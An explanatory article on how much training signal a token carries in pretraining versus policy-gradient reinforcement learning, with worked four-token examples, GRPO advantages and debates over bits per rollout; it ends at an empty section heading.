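# Training signal per token in next-token prediction and policy-gradient reinforcement learning

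## What one token contributes to each kind of training

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words, based on the tokens before them. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the model builds a whole answer by repeating this prediction. Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of existing text, and at each position the training procedure raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Most current models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and the procedure raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in each answer according to the score.

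How much pretraining and reinforcement learning each change a model's weights depends on what a single token does in each stage, as well as on the number of tokens. If a developer used a fifth as many tokens for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, reinforcement learning accounted for a sixth of the tokens, but not necessarily for a sixth of the effect on the weights. The two update formulas are short and nearly identical. They differ in where the token comes from and in the number that multiplies its gradient.

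### From output scores to a weight update

At every position the network outputs one number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the notation of *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), lightly simplified,

p(v) = exp z(v) / Σ exp z(u),

where z(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because the probabilities sum to one, no token can become more likely unless others become less so. That constraint does a surprising amount of the work in both kinds of training.

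The cross-entropy loss measures the model's error at one position as minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and about 1.90 if it was 0.15. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight in the network. A gradient step moves each weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate scales the step.

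This calculation passes through the logits. The loss determines how much to push each logit up or down, and backpropagation (the chain rule, applied layer by layer) converts those pushes into changes to the weights. The conversion depends on the network and the preceding text, and it works the same way in both stages. Comparing the pushes on the logits is therefore enough to show how the two updates differ in form, though equal pushes in different contexts may change the weights differently. Researchers call the gradient of one token's log-probability, with respect to either the logits or the weights, the score vector. Both formulas below use it.

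### A token of existing text

Suppose a model has just read "To solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, first" and, for simplicity, has a vocabulary of only four tokens. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to "expand", 0.3 to "divide", 0.15 to "factor" and 0.05 to "square". The next token in the text is "factor".

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, give the slope of the cross-entropy loss for each logit as the model's probability minus the target probability. A gradient step goes against the slope, so the push has the opposite sign. With ordinary text the target is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the observed token and a 0 for every other:

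push = one-hot(observed token) − p.

In the example, this is (0, 0, 1, 0) minus (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05), or (−0.5, −0.3, +0.85, −0.05). "Factor" goes up and every other token goes down. The upward push equals one minus the probability the model gave the token, so a predictable token contributes little. If the model had given "factor" a probability of 0.99, the push would have been only +0.01.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on a smaller set of chosen example answers, uses the same formula. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes the SFT loss as the cross-entropy used in pretraining, summed over the tokens of the example answers. The remaining difference is a mask. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), every token of a pretraining text has a weight of 1, while in SFT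 the answer's tokens have a weight of 1 and the prompt's tokens have a weight of 0.

In next-token prediction, the text supplies one token at each position, though it is commonly described as supplying a full target distribution over the vocabulary. Every logit receives a push, but the pushes on tokens that did not occur come from the model's own probabilities. "Expand" receives −0.5 because the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and it would receive the same −0.5 if it were an equally good continuation. This matters in practice because, as Xie and colleagues write, the observed token in realistic fine-tuning data is "rarely the only valid continuation".

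Averaging over many texts brings in the distribution of the data. Suppose that in a large corpus this opening, or openings much like it, continued with the four tokens in proportions of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The average of the one-hot vectors over all those texts is then (0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1), and the average push is that vector minus p, or (−0.3, −0.1, +0.35, +0.05). "Square" now moves up, although the single text that contained "factor" pushed it down. In general, the average push is zero only when the model's probabilities match those of the data. Song and colleagues state the same fact for whole texts, where the average loss differs only by a constant from the forward KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from that of the data. Long contexts almost never recur word for word, so a real model gets this average by sharing weights across similar contexts rather than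 from any single position.

Another model can provide a full target distribution at each position. Xie and colleagues replace the one-hot target with a mixture of the observed token and a distribution that leans towards a teacher model's probabilities. The weight on the observed token is the probability that the student already gives it, so the teacher has the most influence where that probability is low. This beat the other fine-tuning methods they compared in all ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset that they tried. The push is still target minus p, but its entries for the tokens that did not occur now include information from the teacher. A teacher can score a model's own answers in the same way, which gives a signal close to this dense.

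### A token the model sampled

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it trains on. Given a prompt, it samples an answer token by token from its own probabilities. One complete sampled answer is called a rollout (also an episode or trajectory). In the simplest and now very common arrangement, the rollout receives an outcome reward, a single score on completion: 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward to train small models on chess puzzles. The reward was 1 only if every move the model played matched the solution, so a single wrong move reduced it to 0.

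The aim is to raise the expected reward, meaning the average over all the rollouts that the model might produce. Nobody can differentiate the checking program, but that turns out to be unnecessary. The derivation in Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, goes as follows. Write the expected reward as a sum, over possible rollouts, of each rollout's probability times its reward. The reward of a given rollout does not depend on the weights, so only the probability needs differentiating. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over rollouts, which sampling can estimate:

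gradient of expected reward = average of [reward × gradient of log-probability of the rollout].

The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Each term's gradient is a score vector, which at the logits equals one-hot(sampled token) − p, as already derived for text. The same reward multiplies every score vector. As Jang (2026) notes in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, a single reward at the end therefore produces the same update whether one treats the answer as one large action or as many small ones, a point that had caused confusion.

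Practitioners rarely use the raw reward. They subtract a baseline, which estimates the model's expected reward on the prompt, and call the result the advantage. For a 0/1 reward, the expected reward is the pass rate, the probability that a rollout succeeds. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, estimates the pass rate by sampling several rollouts for the same prompt and averaging their rewards. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here changes the two values to about +1.73 and −0.58. Lambert points out that this division enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. A lone success among eight gets +2.65, compared with +1 for each success when half the group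 succeeds. Some variants omit the division, and so does the example here.

GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. (An older method, PPO, trains an extra network to estimate a separate value at each token.) The update for one sampled token is then

push = advantage × (one-hot(sampled token) − p).

In practice, GRPO also limits how far the probabilities can move on one batch of rollouts, and sometimes penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model. The limit has no effect on the first gradient step of a batch, so the formula describes the reward-driven part of that update exactly, up to a scale factor for averaging over tokens.

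The quadratic equation now serves as a prompt for reinforcement learning. The model samples "expand", its most probable token, and the rollout later fails, with an advantage of −0.25. The table compares the resulting update with the one from training on the text.

| Token | Probability | Push when the text contains "factor" | Push when the model samples "expand" and the advantage is −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
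| expand | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.125 |
| divide | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.075 |
| factor | 0.15 | +0.85 | +0.0375 |
| square | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.0125 |

The failed rollout lowers "expand" and raises the other three, each in proportion to the probability it already had, so "divide" gains twice as much as "factor". The update doesn't identify "factor" as the better move, because a failed attempt that began with "expand" contains no evidence about "factor". Applied to the logits once at full strength, the push from the text raises the probability of "factor" from 0.15 to about 0.38, and the push from the failed rollout raises it to about 0.16.

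*Beyond the Sampled Token* proves this pattern for GRPO: when a negative update hits a token other than the model's top choice, the top choice gets the largest increase of all the alternatives. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same proportions. (Their expressions include an extra factor, the probability of the sampled token, because they differentiate the probability rather than its logarithm.) They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on 7,500 competition problems with eight rollouts per problem. When they updated the model only on incorrect rollouts, its accuracy on the matching test set rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.3% that full GRPO reached. Training only on correct rollouts gave 74.1%, but with 256 attempts per problem, that model solved only 91.2%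 of the test set at least once, compared with 96.9% for both the untrained model and the one trained only on incorrect rollouts.

Updates that don't identify the right token can still add up to a large improvement if the model's probabilities already favour good alternatives. That is a fair assumption for a model trained on a lot of mathematics, but it fails at first in the four-token example, where most of the probability taken from "expand" goes to "divide".

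A successful rollout, like a text, provides specific tokens to make more likely. If the model samples "factor" and succeeds with an advantage of +0.75, the push is (−0.375, −0.225, +0.6375, −0.0375), three quarters of the push from the text. But the model has to sample "factor" itself first, which takes between six and seven attempts on average at a probability of 0.15. At a probability of one in a million, the model would almost never sample it, whereas a text containing the word would give it a push of almost +1 the first time.

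### Where the information about the task enters

Over tokens that the model samples from its own probabilities, the score vector averages to zero in every coordinate, because it is the one-hot vector minus p and the one-hot vectors average to p. For "expand" in the example, half of all samples give +0.5 and the other half give −0.5. This identity holds for the weights as well as for the logits. It appears as a lemma in OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a set of teaching pages on reinforcement learning. Lambert uses it to show why subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, since a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token multiplies a vector that averages to zero.

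A sampled token carries no information about the task by itself, because it was drawn from the model's own distribution. If every rollout earned the same reward, the raw policy gradient would move the weights at random, with no average direction. GRPO removes even this random movement, because all the advantages in such a group are exactly zero. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) counts these groups, where the rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, as a basic waste in the method, since generating them takes compute but yields no learning signal. A token of human text can teach the model without a reward, because its average push is the data's distribution minus the model's, which is zero only when the two match.

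When the reward depends on the token, the average push on the logits has a direction. Suppose that rollouts succeed 10% of the time after "expand", 20% after "divide", 90% after "factor" and 10% after "square". Weighted by the model's probabilities, these rates give the overall pass rate of 25% used above. The average push on each logit is the token's probability times the gap between its success rate and 25%, or (−0.075, −0.015, +0.0975, −0.0075). Over many rollouts, reinforcement learning therefore raises the logit of "factor" and lowers the others, including "divide", which the failed rollout had raised. The method is limited because each gap is multiplied by the token's probability, so a token that the model hardly ever samples gets hardly any average push on its logit, however good it may be.

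Several papers use the shared form of the two formulas to write one kind of training as a special case of the other. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats SFT as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset, with the advantage set to 1 for every token. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recasts next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with answers one token long. For the two gradients to agree, the reward must be one divided by the current probability for the token in the text, and 0 for every other token. "Factor" has a probability of 15%, so its reward would be about 6.7. The model would sample it 15% of the time, which gives an average weight of 1, the weight that ordinary training applies directly. The other tokens receive no penalty of their own, and their probabilities fall only because softmax makes all the probabilities sum to one.

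Song and colleagues instead express policy-gradient training as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With a 0/1 reward and no baseline, a failed rollout contributes nothing and a successful one contributes the same gradient as a fine-tuning example. The policy gradient therefore amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with more weight on the prompts it solves more often. Their preferred variant weights each correct answer by one over the sampled pass rate, so each gets a weight of 4 when two of eight rollouts succeed. This gives equal total weight to every prompt with at least one success. They built a single training system on this basis, which uses the same loss for pretraining text, example answers and rollouts and varies only the weight on each token.

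These equivalences are correct, and they show that reinforcement learning changes a network through the same kind of mechanism as pretraining. The tokens are still not interchangeable, because Wu and colleagues' version requires a reward function that contains the answer at every position, and Song and colleagues' version requires training examples from a model that can already produce them some of the time.

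People still add up tokens across the two stages, mainly because tokens are a good measure of compute. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) sets out the usual approximation, in which a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to generate a token and about 6N to train on one. A token of text therefore takes 6N operations, and a rollout token that the model generates once and trains on once takes 8N, which is close enough to count both in one budget. Shen and colleagues converted both stages into operations to ask how best to divide a fixed budget between them. For their chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *RLP* (2025), which brings reinforcement learning into pretraining, reports a run on 170 million tokens of input text, or about 6 billion tokens including rollouts, so the comparison model trained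 on 6 billion tokens of ordinary text. People also use these totals to argue about what a finished model is like. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs Are (Still) Mostly Powered by Imitative Learning, Not RL*, starts from reinforcement learning's share of the compute, discounts it heavily because each rollout yields so few bits, and draws conclusions about how human the model's behaviour remains. Compute per token can't support those conclusions by itself, because eight rollouts that all fail take as much compute to generate as eight of the same length of which four succeed, yet under GRPO their reward doesn't change any weights.

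## The view that reinforcement learning carries far less information per token

The two stages can also be compared by counting bits of information instead of arithmetic operations. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits when it happens, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10. The cross-entropy loss is the same quantity in a different unit. When the next token is "factor", to which the model gave a probability of 0.15, the loss is 1.90 and the token carries 2.7 bits. Byrnes's discount on reinforcement learning relies on this kind of count.

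The argument is older than today's language models. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) recounts how Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI, compared intelligence to a cake at a conference in 2016. Unsupervised learning, in which a system predicts some parts of its data from others, was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. LeCun reasoned that predicting raw data provides millions of bits per sample, while reinforcement learning predicts only a value. Researchers at DeepMind replied with a picture of a cake covered in cherries.

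Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, applied the complaint to language models in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A model may make hundreds of long attempts at a problem, and each attempt yields one number, which the algorithm applies to every token in that attempt. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". In July 2026, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* described the argument's basic intuition as extremely obvious and the success of reinforcement learning as a puzzle.

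### Ord's estimate of bits per token

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the difference in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so picking out one token with no other knowledge takes about 16 bits. A model can learn at most that much from a token of text, and only at the very start of training. The figure drops to about 11 bits once the model's probabilities reflect how common each token is, and to a few bits as the model learns to use context. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

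For reinforcement learning, Ord divides one bit by the length of a rollout. Companies rarely publish that length, so he uses figures for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its first version wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 update wrote about 23,000. A success-or-failure score at the end of more than 10,000 tokens gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Agent tasks, in which a model works through a long job such as software engineering, give even less information per token. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which gives less than one bit per million tokens.

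Three bits per token for next-token prediction is 30,000 times the 0.0001 bits per token for reinforcement learning, and 3 million times one bit per million tokens. The ratios per operation are about the same, since a rollout token and a text token need similar amounts of compute. Ord summarizes the difference as a thousandfold to millionfold loss in what a model can learn per hour of training.

He checks the 3 bits against the size of GPT-4, which he estimates has about 10¹² parameters, taking up about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That is about 3 bits of storage per token, which matches his figure, but a network doesn't use all of its storage for knowledge. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, cites experiments that put the capacity of neural networks at about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept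 about 0.2 bits per token. His argument still holds, because even 0.2 bits is 2,000 times the figure for long reasoning.

If rollouts stay the same length, a low number of bits per token multiplies the number of tokens needed for each bit by a constant, so it doesn't by itself make reinforcement learning slow down as developers scale it up. If rollouts get longer during training, as they did in some of Thinking Machines' own runs, the number of tokens needed for each bit rises. For example, if the length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the number of rollouts, so a hundred times as many tokens provide only ten times as many rewards.

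### Why a 0/1 reward provides at most one bit

John Schulman of Thinking Machines reached a similar count from the mathematics of the policy gradient. In supervised learning, the number of bits per example grows with the number of tokens, but policy-gradient methods learn only through the advantage, which supplies O(1) bits per rollout, regardless of length.

Schulman calculated totals for whole training runs. His team trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 rollouts per problem. At one bit per rollout, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. Those 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most one bit each. Schulman puts the usual loss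 on language-model data at about 1 bit per token, lower than Ord's 3. At that rate, 5.3 million tokens of text, a few dozen novels, would carry as many bits as all of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. He used these totals to predict that a small added set of parameters could hold everything a model learns in such a run.

The bound of one bit follows from a standard result called the data-processing inequality, according to which no calculation on a signal can increase the information that the signal contains about something else. The measure is mutual information, written I(X; Y), the average number of bits by which observing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Let R be the unknown rule that decides which answers succeed, and let G be the weight update from one rollout. Take the current weights, the baseline and the whole history of training as given. Then:

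I(G; R) ≤ I(rollout and reward; R) = I(reward; R, given the rollout) ≤ h(p) ≤ 1 bit.

The first step is the data-processing inequality, since the algorithm calculates G from the rollout and its reward and from nothing else that depends on R. The second step holds because the model sampled the rollout from its own probabilities, so the tokens alone contain no new information about R. Only the reward does. The third step uses the fact that a variable can't carry more information than its own uncertainty. For a 0/1 reward with pass rate p, that uncertainty is the binary entropy,

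h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Binary entropy peaks at 1 bit, when the pass rate p is 0.5. It is 0.81 bits at the 25% pass rate of the quadratic example and 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1%. The bound applies to the average over rollouts, so a single rollout may carry more. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, a success carries about 10 bits, but each failure carries almost nothing, and the average is 0.011 bits.

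The gradient contains more than one bit, but the extra bits aren't about the task. This answers the common objection that a gradient with billions of entries must contain far more than one bit. Suppose again that the model samples "expand", whose score vector at the logits is (+0.5, −0.3, −0.15, −0.05). With the pass rate as baseline, the advantage is +0.75 after a success and −0.25 after a failure. The gradient at the logits is then either (+0.375, −0.225, −0.1125, −0.0375) or (−0.125, +0.075, +0.0375, +0.0125). Both are multiples of the score vector, which anyone with the weights and the sampled tokens could calculate before grading the answer. The grade determines only the number that multiplies it. The same is true for a rollout of 10,000 tokens in a model with a trillion parameters. One bit can still decide between two large movements of the weights, since nothing in the proof limits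 how large they are.

GRPO complicates the count slightly because it calculates each advantage from the rewards of the whole group, so the natural unit is the group of K rollouts, which has K rewards and so at most K bits. The limit is much lower for many mathematics problems. In a simple model of such problems, each prompt has exactly one correct final answer, and a rollout succeeds if it ends with that answer. Suppose K rollouts give M different final answers. Either none of these is correct, or exactly one is and every rollout that gave it succeeds, so there are only M + 1 possible patterns of reward. The pattern therefore carries at most log₂(M + 1) bits. Since M can't exceed K, the group supplies at most log₂(K + 1) bits.

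For 8 rollouts this is 3.2 bits instead of 8, and for 32 rollouts it is 5.0 instead of 32. Schulman's 320,000 bits for the MATH run therefore fall to about 50,000. If all of R1-Zero's questions had a single correct answer, its 5.3 million bits would fall to about 1.4 million. Even these reduced limits are too high when the model has little idea of the answer. Eight different guesses among a thousand equally likely answers supply about 0.09 bits in total, because they will almost certainly all be wrong.

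### How the comparison changes with the pass rate

Ord and Schulman mostly treat a reward as worth one bit and focus on how many tokens it takes to obtain that reward. Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy's interviewer, has argued that this covers only half of the problem, because bits per unit of compute equal samples per unit of compute times bits per sample. He argues that bits per sample also favour pretraining for most of a model's development.

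To isolate that factor, Patel considers one-token answers. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Supervised learning supplies the token itself, which carries −log₂ p bits. Reinforcement learning supplies only success or failure, which carries h(p) bits on average. For an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, p is one in 100,000, so the label carries 16.6 bits and the reward about 0.00018. In Patel's plot the two curves meet at p = 0.5, where each gives 1 bit. Above that point the reward seems to carry more. At p = 0.9, for instance, −log₂ p is 0.15 bits and h(p) is 0.47.

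That can't be right for a question with a single correct answer. Anyone who has the correct token can work out whether any guess was correct, so the reward can't carry more information on average than the label. The error comes from comparing an average with a single case. The binary entropy is an average over success and failure, but −log₂ p is the surprise only when the token with probability p turns out to be correct. A fair comparison has to average the label's information over all the tokens that might be correct.

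The four-token example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose now that the model is calibrated, so that "expand", "divide", "factor" and "square" really are the correct token in 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of cases. The label then carries

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 1.65 bits

on average. For the reward, the model first samples a token and then receives a grade for it. A guess of "expand" yields h(0.5), or 1 bit, "divide" yields 0.88, "factor" 0.61 and "square" 0.29. Weighted by how often the model samples each token, these average 0.87 bits, about half of what the label provides.

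If only two tokens are possible, the label and the reward carry the same amount of information, because a wrong guess identifies the right token. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both carry 0.47 bits. The correction therefore removes the region where reinforcement learning seemed to carry more information, which strengthens Patel's conclusion. It also shows that the gap can be small for one-token answers. A ratio in the thousands requires either a very low pass rate or a very long rollout.

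Patel then redraws the plot with the pass rate on a logarithmic scale, assuming that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same compute. The range in which rewards carry much information shrinks to a narrow band at the right-hand edge. That assumption is doubtful, since measured scaling laws relate compute to loss, not to pass rate. A scale that gave equal width to each tenfold fall in the error rate would stretch the region from 90% to 99%, which Patel's scale compresses to almost nothing. The practical advice doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Each reward carries the most information when the model succeeds about half the time, which is a reason to pretrain first, to make tasks harder as the model improves and, in games, to train against an equally strong opponent.

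### How much of a demonstration is about the task

For supervised learning, all of these counts include every bit of surprise in the text. Ahmad Beirami, a machine-learning researcher, objected to this in the online debate that followed Schulman's post. Much of the surprise in a worked solution is unrelated to why it works, such as the writer's choice between "so" and "hence" or among several equally good methods. Beirami counts only the bits that distinguish successful answers from unsuccessful ones. A successful demonstration carries log₂(1/α) such bits, where α is the probability that a sampled rollout would succeed.

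The formula is easy to derive in a simplified case. Suppose the model could write any of M answers with equal probability, a fraction α of them succeed, and the learner has no information about which. Specifying one answer out of M takes log₂ M bits. If the learner already had the list of successful answers, specifying one of those would take only log₂(αM) bits, which would only distinguish between answers that all succeed. The difference, log₂(1/α), is the information the demonstration provides about the task, and the number of tokens doesn't appear in it.

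| Chance that a sampled rollout succeeds | Task-relevant bits in one demonstration | Bits in one rollout with a 0/1 reward, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| One in a million | 20 | 0.00002 |

At a 90% success rate, the reward does carry more information. This is consistent with the correction to Patel's plot, which assumed a single correct answer. When many answers are acceptable, seeing one of them doesn't reveal whether a different answer would have failed, and failures are informative when they are rare.

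At a pass rate of 25%, a demonstration of 10,000 tokens carries about 10,000 bits of surprise, at 1 bit per token, but only 2 bits about how to succeed. A rollout of the same length carries 0.81 bits. Counting only the bits about how to succeed reduces supervised learning's advantage on that task from more than 10,000 times to about 2.5 times. This seriously weakens Ord's ratio as a way to compare how the two stages teach a particular skill.

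Length can still matter indirectly, because a longer task may have more steps that the model could get wrong. If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. A demonstration then carries about 15 bits. Doubling the number of such steps doubles the bits, but adding routine tokens between them doesn't change the total.

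A developer who collects the model's own successes to get the larger number still has to run the search that somebody else has already done for a demonstration. At a success rate of one in a million, finding one success takes a million rollouts on average, and the rewards of all those rollouts together carry about 21 bits, roughly what a single demonstration contains.

Beirami's count also covers one task at a time, while pretraining text covers thousands of subjects. The choice between "so" and "hence" is irrelevant to solving an equation but useful for learning how people write. Ord's 3 bits per token may therefore be closer to the right figure for general knowledge than Beirami's 2 bits per solution.

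### An experiment on memorising a number

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a direct test of Schulman's argument in a very simple setting. The author trained small neural networks to output one randomly chosen number between 1 and N. Some networks trained on the number itself, some received a reward only for an exact match, and some received a reward that depended on how close the guess was. The write-up reports 60 training runs, although ten random starts for each of three methods at three sizes would make 90.

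| N | Episodes needed with the number itself | With a right-or-wrong reward | With a distance-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 7,004 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | Not learned in 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | Not learned in 10,000 |

The gap between the first two methods is large and grows with N, as the theory predicts. Supervised learning was measured to be about 65 times as fast, and the binary entropy of the reward explains this ratio better than the author's comparison does. A first guess among 100 values has a 1% chance of being right, so its reward carries 0.08 bits on average, about 80 times less than the 6.6 bits in a number between 1 and 100. The author compares those 6.6 bits with 1 bit for the reward, which would make supervised learning less than seven times as fast.

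With the right-or-wrong reward, the networks needed more than N episodes at every size, while random guessing with repeats allowed takes N tries on average to hit the target. The number of episodes grew roughly as N to the power 0.89, which the author interprets as slightly better than random search. The counts don't support that interpretation, because the excess over N was proportionally largest at N = 10, which is enough to bring the exponent below 1.

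If the distance-based reward gives the exact distance, a single guess narrows the target to at most two values, so it carries far more information than a right-or-wrong reward. Yet the networks trained with it learned much more slowly than those trained with the right-or-wrong reward, or didn't learn at all. The author's explanation is that they kept making near misses, which earned partial credit.

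The same author also tried the task on a billion-parameter language model, but only 3 of 120 runs succeeded, which the author attributes to poor settings. The evidence therefore comes from small networks guessing an arbitrary number, a task where prior knowledge could not help. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model usually starts from a much better position.

### Ceilings and amounts learned

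Ord warns that his figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn from a token. A model may learn less in either stage, so the higher limit for pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model learns more from it. He adds that some internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is worth very little to a user, while success at a task is nearly always relevant to it. Schulman similarly notes that a model can learn less than the one-bit bound allows. If it never earns a reward, its advantage is always zero and it learns nothing. He also limits the bound to policy-gradient methods, since a system that learned to predict its surroundings as well as its score could learn much more from each episode.

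The method with the higher ceiling on information can even perform worse. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* considers a common two-stage procedure in which developers first train a reward model on a dataset, such as human preferences between answers, and then use it for reinforcement learning. This procedure gives the strongest results in fine-tuning, even though training directly on the dataset ought to be at least as good. The reward model can lose information from the dataset but can't add any, and sampling from the model being trained can't add any either.

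A bit count can mislead partly because it measures the facts a learner is missing and ignores the calculations it has yet to do. The roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 follow from the equation, so a perfect reasoner would gain no information from a grader who confirmed them, but a language model can still improve a great deal from that confirmation. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) defend studying information before computation, as Claude Shannon did for communication. But they note that the aim of communication is to transmit bits, whereas in reinforcement learning bits are only a means to reward, and some are more useful than others.

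Ord still thinks the ratio is too large to dismiss. For pretraining to teach as little per token as reinforcement learning does on agent tasks, it would have to teach less than one bit per million tokens. GPT-4 would then contain less than one bit of real information per 100,000 parameters, which seems far too little for a model that can answer questions on so many subjects.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning succeeds by greatly improving a model in a few areas without improving it in others. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at Go or at individual Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that developers hadn't planned for, from Ming dynasty politics to *Harry Potter* fan fiction. Ord therefore predicted in 2025 that, as reinforcement learning made up more of training, models would show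 fewer of the unplanned abilities that users kept finding in GPT-3 and GPT-4. But a few bits about a widely useful habit, such as checking one's work, could improve a model in many areas at once, so the prediction doesn't follow from the number of bits alone.

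## The view that a few well-aimed bits outweigh many general ones

Reinforcement learning is often fast, although the bit counts suggest it should be slow. In a July 2026 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge called this a puzzle and pointed out that a model can go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Large gains sometimes appear within ten steps. At R1-Zero's batch size, those ten steps supply 5,120 rewards, or at most 640 bytes. Millidge at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, then looked for an explanation that would fit these results.

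Millidge's explanation resembles Beirami's objection but covers text in general, not only worked solutions. Most words in a text have little to do with any particular task, so a model that predicts them learns a task such as solving equations only as a side effect. Millidge argues that most of the bits in text are noise for learning that task, while the single bit in a reward is all signal.

Millidge compares this with lowering the learning rate late in pretraining. Smaller steps average out more of the noise, and the loss falls sharply within hundreds or thousands of steps. That gain is spread over the huge number of small tasks that make up text prediction, so no single task improves much. Reinforcement learning concentrates a similar gain on a few tasks.

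Millidge accepts the ceilings on bits per rollout, and agrees that rewards can only produce changes that a few bits can specify and could not teach a model a language from scratch. Millidge thinks older game-playing systems needed so much play to master even simple Atari games because they started with no knowledge and had to learn everything from rewards.

### How resampling separates useful features from incidental ones

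Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, describe how a reward could separate the features of a rollout that affect its success from those that don't. Only the useful features correlate with the reward, so their effects add up as the model samples more rollouts, while the effects of the others cancel. A demonstration has no score, so SFT must treat every token as equally informative, and the model has to store the incidental details along with the method. They use this argument to explain why SFT needed far more trainable parameters than reinforcement learning in their experiments.

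In the quadratic example, about 150 of 1,000 rollouts begin with "factor". These succeed 90% of the time, compared with 25% overall, so their average advantage is +0.65 and their advantages sum to about +98. Suppose also that half of all rollouts contain the word "so" and half contain "hence", and that the choice has no effect on success. The advantages of the 500 rollouts with "so" then sum to zero on average, with a random error of about 10. With a hundred times as many rollouts, the first sum grows a hundredfold, to about 9,750, while the random error in the second grows only tenfold, to about 100.

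Random variation also cancels in SFT. If many people wrote the demonstrations and half of them preferred "so", the average push on both words would be zero for a model that also used "so" half the time, because the push equals the data's proportions minus the model's. But SFT also teaches habits that the demonstrations share. A model trained on one author who always writes "hence" will learn that word as firmly as it learns to factor, whereas a reward for correct answers would not teach it to prefer the word. The argument of Morris and colleagues therefore works best against demonstrations from a single teacher with consistent quirks.

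The argument is much weaker when the comparison is with fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers. In the example, 54% of successful rollouts begin with "factor" (0.15 × 0.9 / 0.25), compared with 15% of all rollouts, while "so" appears in half of both groups. Fine-tuning on the successes therefore pushes "factor" up by 0.39 on average and doesn't push "so" at all, because filtering the answers by grade has already separated the two features. Only a quarter of rollouts succeed, so the push per sampled rollout is 0.39 × 0.25 = 0.0975, which equals the average push on "factor" from the policy gradient earlier.

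### Fine-tuning on a model's own successes

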